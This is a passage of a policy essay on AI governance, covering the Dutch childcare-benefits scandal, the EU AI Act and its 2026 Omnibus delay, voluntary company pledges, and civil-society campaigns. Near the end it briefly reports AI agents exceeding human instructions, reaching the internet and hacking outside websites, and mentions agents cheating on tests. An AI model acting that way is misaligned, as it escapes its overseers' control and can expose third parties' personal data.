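The tax office was already breaking a binding law. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data-protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million because the tax office had kept Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file without needing them, used citizenship in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The regulator found the last two practices discriminatory as well as unlawful, and found that a less intrusive method could have replaced the citizenship factor. The tax office still had the second nationalities of more than 1.4 million people on file in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

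The regulator received a tip in April 2017, and the tax office kept citizenship in the model until October 2018. Amnesty International notes that the regulator began investigating only in 2019 and that the tax office repeatedly misled it. The regulator published its findings in July 2020 and imposed the fine in November 2021, more than four and a half years after the tip. The law did have some effect. The tax office stopped searching by nationality in June 2019 and finished deleting the second nationalities a year later, and the minister accepted the findings.

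The GDPR also had a gap, because its right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic covers only fully automated decisions. Parents whose applications the system approved automatically had this right, but it didn't extend to the parents who most needed it, those the system flagged as suspicious, because an official then reviewed their files.

Non-binding oversight achieved even less. In 2017 the National Ombudsman strongly criticised the tax office and recommended compensation, but the government ignored the report. The data-protection regulator could impose a penalty, though its chairman admitted that the fine could not undo what had happened (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021).

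The regulator fined the tax office again in April 2022, over a fraud blacklist. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) lists several violations, including a failure involving the data protection officer's advice on an impact assessment. The case is a warning for the groups, because it shows that an organisation can mishandle an assessment even when the law requires one.

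The scandal is good evidence for transparency and checks before use, but weaker evidence that binding law protects people by itself, since the GDPR and its Dutch predecessor applied throughout the period covered by the fine. In March 2024, Amnesty still said that supervisors lacked powers and that people waited more than a year for a response to their complaints, according to NL Times' *Dutch government not eliminating risks of ethnic profiling* (2024).

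### What the groups won and lost in the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. In *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, Jakubowska, Noori, Hakobyan and colleagues (2024), from EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty and other organisations, compared the final text with their demands. They judged it harshly and listed many missed opportunities, but the coalition had also won a good deal.

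The groups' campaign persuaded legislators to require fundamental rights impact assessments, which the Commission had not proposed. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems and include a summary of the assessment. The Act partly bans predictive policing, live face recognition in public, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. People can complain to a regulator and, in some cases, have a right to an explanation.

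The assessments are weaker than the groups wanted. A deployer must list the risks and describe what it will do if they occur, but Jakubowska and colleagues found no explicit duty to decide whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. Negotiators also removed a requirement to involve outside groups and affected people. Private companies do not have to register their use of high-risk systems, and public-interest organisations did not get the right to complain that the coalition had sought for them.

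Police and migration authorities received the broadest exceptions. The Act bars employers from using emotion recognition on staff but allows border agencies to use it on asylum seekers. These authorities register their systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see. The EU's large migration databases do not have to comply until 2030.

The Act also allows retrospective face recognition, in which police search recorded footage for a face. The coalition warned that suspicion of any crime might be enough to justify a search, a lower threshold than under data-protection law. But data-protection law still applies, so the Act's lower threshold does not simply replace the higher one.

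Systems used solely for national security fall outside the Act, even if a private company runs them. The coalition objected to this exemption on the same legal grounds that Amnesty had raised against the Convention's. European companies can also export systems that the EU bans at home, and exported high-risk systems do not need the safeguards the Act requires inside the EU.

The coalition especially criticized a change to the high-risk category. Under the Commission's proposal, every use on the high-risk list carried the full duties. Under the final Act, a company can decide that its system is not high-risk even though the use is on the list. It must normally explain its decision in the public database, but not if it sells to police or migration authorities. This creates the conflict of interest that Access Now had warned about in 2021.

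The exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people, which always count as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits, and the Dutch regulator had classified the childcare model as profiling. A company selling a similar model today probably could not exempt it. Once that part of the Act applied, the benefits office would have to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

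### The Digital Omnibus

The EU postponed most of the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Parliament approved it in June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The change came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

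The National Law Review reported that those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they start in 2028. The impact assessments that the groups had won are also delayed, because they are a duty on users of high-risk systems. Philip Haynes noted in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the Omnibus also simplifies obligations for smaller organisations.

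Some of the changes strengthen the Act. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The earlier bans remain in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the Commission's AI Office gained a larger enforcement role and that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

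The provision on bias could help people in the Dutch parents' position, because investigators would struggle to show that a model disadvantages people of foreign descent without data on descent. But letting an authority keep such data carries risks, as the tax office's files on second nationalities showed.

The official justification was that companies needed help to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, described the measures as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions and risk-based approach. Lewis Silkin (2026) also cited "acknowledged implementation challenges". This justification has some merit, because companies would have had little time to use the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk before the original deadline. Paul Weiss noted that the drafts coincided with the final text of the Omnibus.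 But the Commission was responsible for the guidelines, and the delay harms the people these systems assess.

Critics who think the Act too strict were also dissatisfied. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considered the changes mostly cosmetic and thought they only gave Brussels more time. If critics like Raposo prevail, the duties could be cut before they apply.

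In 2021 Access Now said that its priority was an effective law, not merely an EU law on AI, and that any amendment to the Act must increase protection for fundamental rights, "not water them down". The new bans meet that test, but the delay does not. The delay also means the EU will take longer to keep its promise to apply the Convention to companies.

Relying on a statute still gave the groups some protection. The Commission could not suspend the duties without the agreement of Parliament and the Council, which took eight months, and the amended law contained two more bans. But duties that have not yet started are easy to postpone, because nobody has been able to use them. A benefits office that starts scoring parents in January 2027 will have to obey the GDPR, as the Dutch tax office did, but the AI Act will not require it to assess the effect on the parents' rights first.

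## Company pledges, AI summits and the UN dialogue, 2023–2026

The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and then postponed most of its high-risk duties. The White House moved faster by asking companies for voluntary commitments on AI, and in July 2023 it announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had accepted eight of them. Over the next three years, governments collected similar promises at AI summits, at the UN and again at the White House. Access Now and Amnesty criticised the summits for producing no binding rules, while CAIDP asked an American regulator to apply existing law.

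### The promises and the groups' reactions

Eight more companies joined the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let testers attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to guard the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to study risks to society. They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

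On the day of the announcement, EPIC (2023), the privacy organisation that Rotenberg once led, said it agreed with the Biden administration that "voluntary commitments are not enough". It asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. Access Now does not appear to have commented on the commitments.

The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in England that November, and 29 governments signed its declaration on AI safety. Just before it opened, Amnesty International (2023) warned the British hosts against "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'". It also joined more than 100 other organisations in asking them to prioritise the workers and communities most affected by AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover risk management, accountability and transparency.

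Amnesty International and Access Now found the Paris summit of February 2025 disappointing. Amnesty International (2025) called civil society's place on the main agenda "wholly inadequate" and complained that the organisers had not helped activists who needed French visas. Access Now welcomed a new fund for public-interest AI but called the summit's closing statement "devoid of tangible action". It also thought the summit fell below the standard of recent UN General Assembly resolutions, which oppose AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Like the summit's statement, those resolutions are not binding.

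The February 2026 summit in New Delhi ended with a declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, that refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas called the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections. Amnesty had documented an automated system in the Indian state of Telangana that excluded thousands of people from support with food, income and housing. People excluded in this way could not go to court over a breach of the declaration, because it is not binding.

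The UN's main text on digital policy, the Global Digital Compact of 2024, is also non-binding. It led to a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. When the UN consulted on their design, Access Now (2025) mostly asked it to build both around human rights, keep the panel free of political influence and avoid duplicating existing forums. Access Now (2026) used the Geneva meeting, itself a non-binding forum, to call for binding legal standards on surveillance technology and AI, and for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of humanitarian law.

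OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards. CAIDP does not appear to have published a statement on the Accord.

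### The argument against pledges

Put together, the objections of the groups and their allies form an argument in four steps.

The case against voluntary rules starts with companies' control over their own pledges. A government can ask for a pledge, but the company has to accept the wording, and it can rewrite its own principles whenever it likes. Access Now pointed out that a week before the Paris summit, Google changed the ethical guidelines that had kept its AI out of weapons and surveillance. Google needed nobody's consent to do this, whereas the European Commission needed consent to delay the AI Act. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the Accord leaves the companies to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

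Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company has kept its pledges. Only one of the eight commitments of 2023, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Governments can also withhold information. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked President Trump to release the voluntary framework under which federal officials review the most advanced AI systems. The Accord's outside auditors could make companies easier to check, but the public will learn little unless someone publishes the auditors' findings.

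A voluntary pledge carries no penalty of its own, but American consumer law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against a company that deceives consumers, including by falsely promising to follow voluntary principles. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that wrongly claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two schemes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. But the agency must choose to act and then prove the breach, and a company that promised to "protect children", as the 2023 signatories did, would have plenty of room to dispute that it had broken its promise.

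The last step in the argument, that pledges give governments a reason to delay law, has the least evidence. Amnesty International argued that the summits advanced "soft governance instruments" through which industry and government deepened their alliances, while the gap between the industry's power and the protection of rights kept growing. This doesn't show that governments would have passed laws without the pledges. The EU adopted the AI Act in the middle of this period. The Trump administration objects to international rules on principle. Its technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported, and criticized "bureaucracies and centralized control". The administration would probably resist a treaty even if no company had signed a pledge.

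### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

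The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the separate commitments varied just as much:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 53% |
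| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives 17% for model weights. The difference matches the score of one company, Palantir, which is zero in the text and 100% in the table.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, though it may still have done so. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and most of the commitments didn't oblige them to publish anything. The scores can also be too high. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet most of that half got full scores for marking such content. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on safety because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta earned its point on protecting children through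 partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what anyone did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that followed averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI, which scored 83%, might have scored the same without signing. The results therefore support the second step of the argument much better than the third. Four researchers with a detailed rubric and hundreds of documents often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments, and an ordinary customer would be even less able to.

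The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) reported on 200 of the world's most influential technology companies. None gave evidence of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment covering the AI it develops, buys or uses. Some reported assessments but disclosed little about whom they had considered or what they had found.

This result is striking after eight years of ethics principles, but "comprehensive" is a demanding standard, and a company that had carefully assessed only its riskiest product would still fail it. Like any study of disclosure, the survey also covers only what companies publish. A bank could test its lending software rigorously but score zero because it published nothing, while a competitor with an impressive report refused loans unfairly. Finding out which bank treated applicants better would require access to their lending decisions.

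Neither study compares pledges with law. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that most policies of both kinds were too recent to say much about how well they work. The World Benchmarking Alliance expects companies' conduct and pressure from investors to matter as much as regulation. Investors managing more than $11 trillion have questioned companies about AI through the Alliance's coalition. These investors can press a company for evidence, but people harmed by its software still need another way to get a remedy.

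### CAIDP's complaints to the FTC

CAIDP had tried to use existing law before the White House announced its commitments. *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), a complaint CAIDP filed on 30 March, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, block further commercial releases of its GPT-4 model and require safeguards. The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and CAIDP argued that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. Much of its evidence came from OpenAI, whose own safety document had acknowledged that the model could reinforce demeaning stereotypes about marginalised groups. CAIDP therefore argued that OpenAI had released GPT-4 knowing the risk.

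The complaint also tried to give non-binding principles some legal force. CAIDP described the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the 2018 Universal Guidelines as "established public policies" under the Act. The Act lets the FTC consider such policies as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for its decision. The argument is plausible for the OECD principles, which the US government had endorsed, but harder to make for the Universal Guidelines, which came from a civil-society coalition.

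A CAIDP representative told the FTC that the agency had not acknowledged the group's complaint. CAIDP sent more evidence on 10 July. Four days later, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) reported that the agency had opened an investigation. CAIDP (2023) said that the FTC's questions closely followed its complaint, which suggests, but does not prove, that the complaint had some influence. In November, CAIDP filed a second supplement accusing OpenAI of failing to uphold commitments, and urged the FTC to issue an order. The FTC does not appear to have issued one.

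Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, noted that news of a new FTC investigation came one day after the companies had signed the Accord. The FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The New York Post, which broke the story, said the investigation had been under way for months, so the Accord cannot have prompted it.

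In an investigation, the FTC can obtain internal documents that Wang and colleagues could not see, and it did not need Congress to pass an AI law first. But CAIDP could only ask the FTC to act. It could not make the agency investigate, finish or publish anything, and the same was true of its complaint about Zoom. To fill this gap, the groups demand that public-interest organisations be able to go to court.

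### The case for voluntary measures

Defenders of pledges usually argue first that they are faster to make than laws. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation (2023), an American think tank, argued that soft law "can be created and refined much faster" than legislation. The EU's AI Act supports their point, as it took three years from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to its adoption in 2024. A law can also become outdated in that time, as the Commission's draft nearly did when chatbots arrived.

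Pledges are also more flexible than laws. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the 2023 commitments, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, and use the same approach in countries with different laws. This flexibility matters most in technical work such as red-teaming, where nobody yet knows the best method, and much less for a ban on social scoring, which doesn't depend on finding one.

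The strongest argument for soft law is probably that it draws wider participation. The Seoul signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese company, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and neither country has signed the Convention. The United States rejects global governance of AI but still sent a White House adviser to speak at the UN Dialogue, according to Brookings. Before the New Delhi summit, the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA made a similar case in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, which advocated "accountable voluntary mechanisms" and outcomes that suited India's interests. Mondaq (2026) defended the summit's results while granting that non-binding outcomes are less durable than the world needs.

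Voluntary commitments can also outlast binding rules. President Biden's executive order on AI had legal force within the federal government, but his successor rescinded it. Nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments, partly because they required so little.

A pledge may also lead to law. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, which would be the clearest example. Several American states already have laws on the safety of advanced AI, but it is hard to show that pledges produced them. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lawmakers behind three such laws, stresses recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. Such incidents may do more to persuade legislators than a company's record of keeping its promises.

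The groups can accept most of this defence and still argue for binding law. Speed and wide participation are reasons to have pledges while a law is being prepared, and Access Now's work at the UN is consistent with that. But speed and wide participation do not help someone in Telangana who has lost food support and needs that decision reversed.

### Present harms and existential risk

The groups have also quarrelled with other advocates of regulation. In 2024 Access Now described organisations focused on "existential" risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, as a threat to rights-based governance. It linked them to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, and called their approach "radically utilitarian". It argued that they distracted the public from surveillance, online abuse of women and other present harms with "science fiction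 risks that will never materialize".

This combines two claims, the first being that officials have limited time and spend it on the wrong problem. The Bletchley summit gives this some support, because its agenda centred on AI safety risks and Amnesty had to ask for attention to the people already affected. But an opinion piece in the Deccan Herald said the summit, though exclusive, was the closest governments had come to concrete commitments with tangible requirements for companies. Concern about extreme risks may have helped persuade ministers to attend.

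The other claim, that the risks will never materialise, was rash. The Associated Press reported that by September 2026 AI companies had disclosed cases of their agents exceeding human instructions, getting onto the internet and hacking outside websites. These incidents are far less serious than human extinction, but they are failures of control, and an agent that breaks into a website can expose the personal data of the site's users.

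Groups worried about extreme risks can reply that they want much the same remedy. In May 2026, the White House considered government oversight of testing. The Future of Life Institute, a leading organisation in this camp, took this as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, lists engineered pandemics alongside systematic human rights violations. It asks governments for binding international prohibitions with enforcement, and cites agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. By its own count, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support it.

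CAIDP never fully belonged to either camp. The termination obligation in the Universal Guidelines already dealt with loss of control, and in March 2023 its leaders called for a pause "before we lose control". CAIDP listed a meeting on AI red lines at the University of California, Berkeley, among its events in October 2025.

Access Now has changed its position less, though the groups around it have shifted somewhat. It belongs to the Global Digital Rights Coalition and helped write the coalition's submission, Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026). After the Geneva meeting, that coalition and four others issued a joint assessment, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked for bans or moratoria on biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring, and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological,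 radiological and nuclear threats. They also named the Council of Europe's Convention as a framework on which governments could converge, two years after Access Now had harshly dismissed it. However, a coalition text does not commit every member to every line, and Access Now's own speech in Geneva did not mention catastrophic risks.

The two camps now agree more on the need for binding rules than on what regulators should check. The coalitions in Geneva wanted human rights law to decide which uses are unacceptable, so they would examine how a police force uses a face-recognition network and on whom. A regulator worried about pandemics would test what a model can do before anyone uses it. The police network would pass that test because it cannot help anyone make a pathogen. A model that can help might reach the public before it has violated anyone's rights, so a review of uses alone could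 miss it. A law that covered both dangers would need to check both how AI is used and what it can do.
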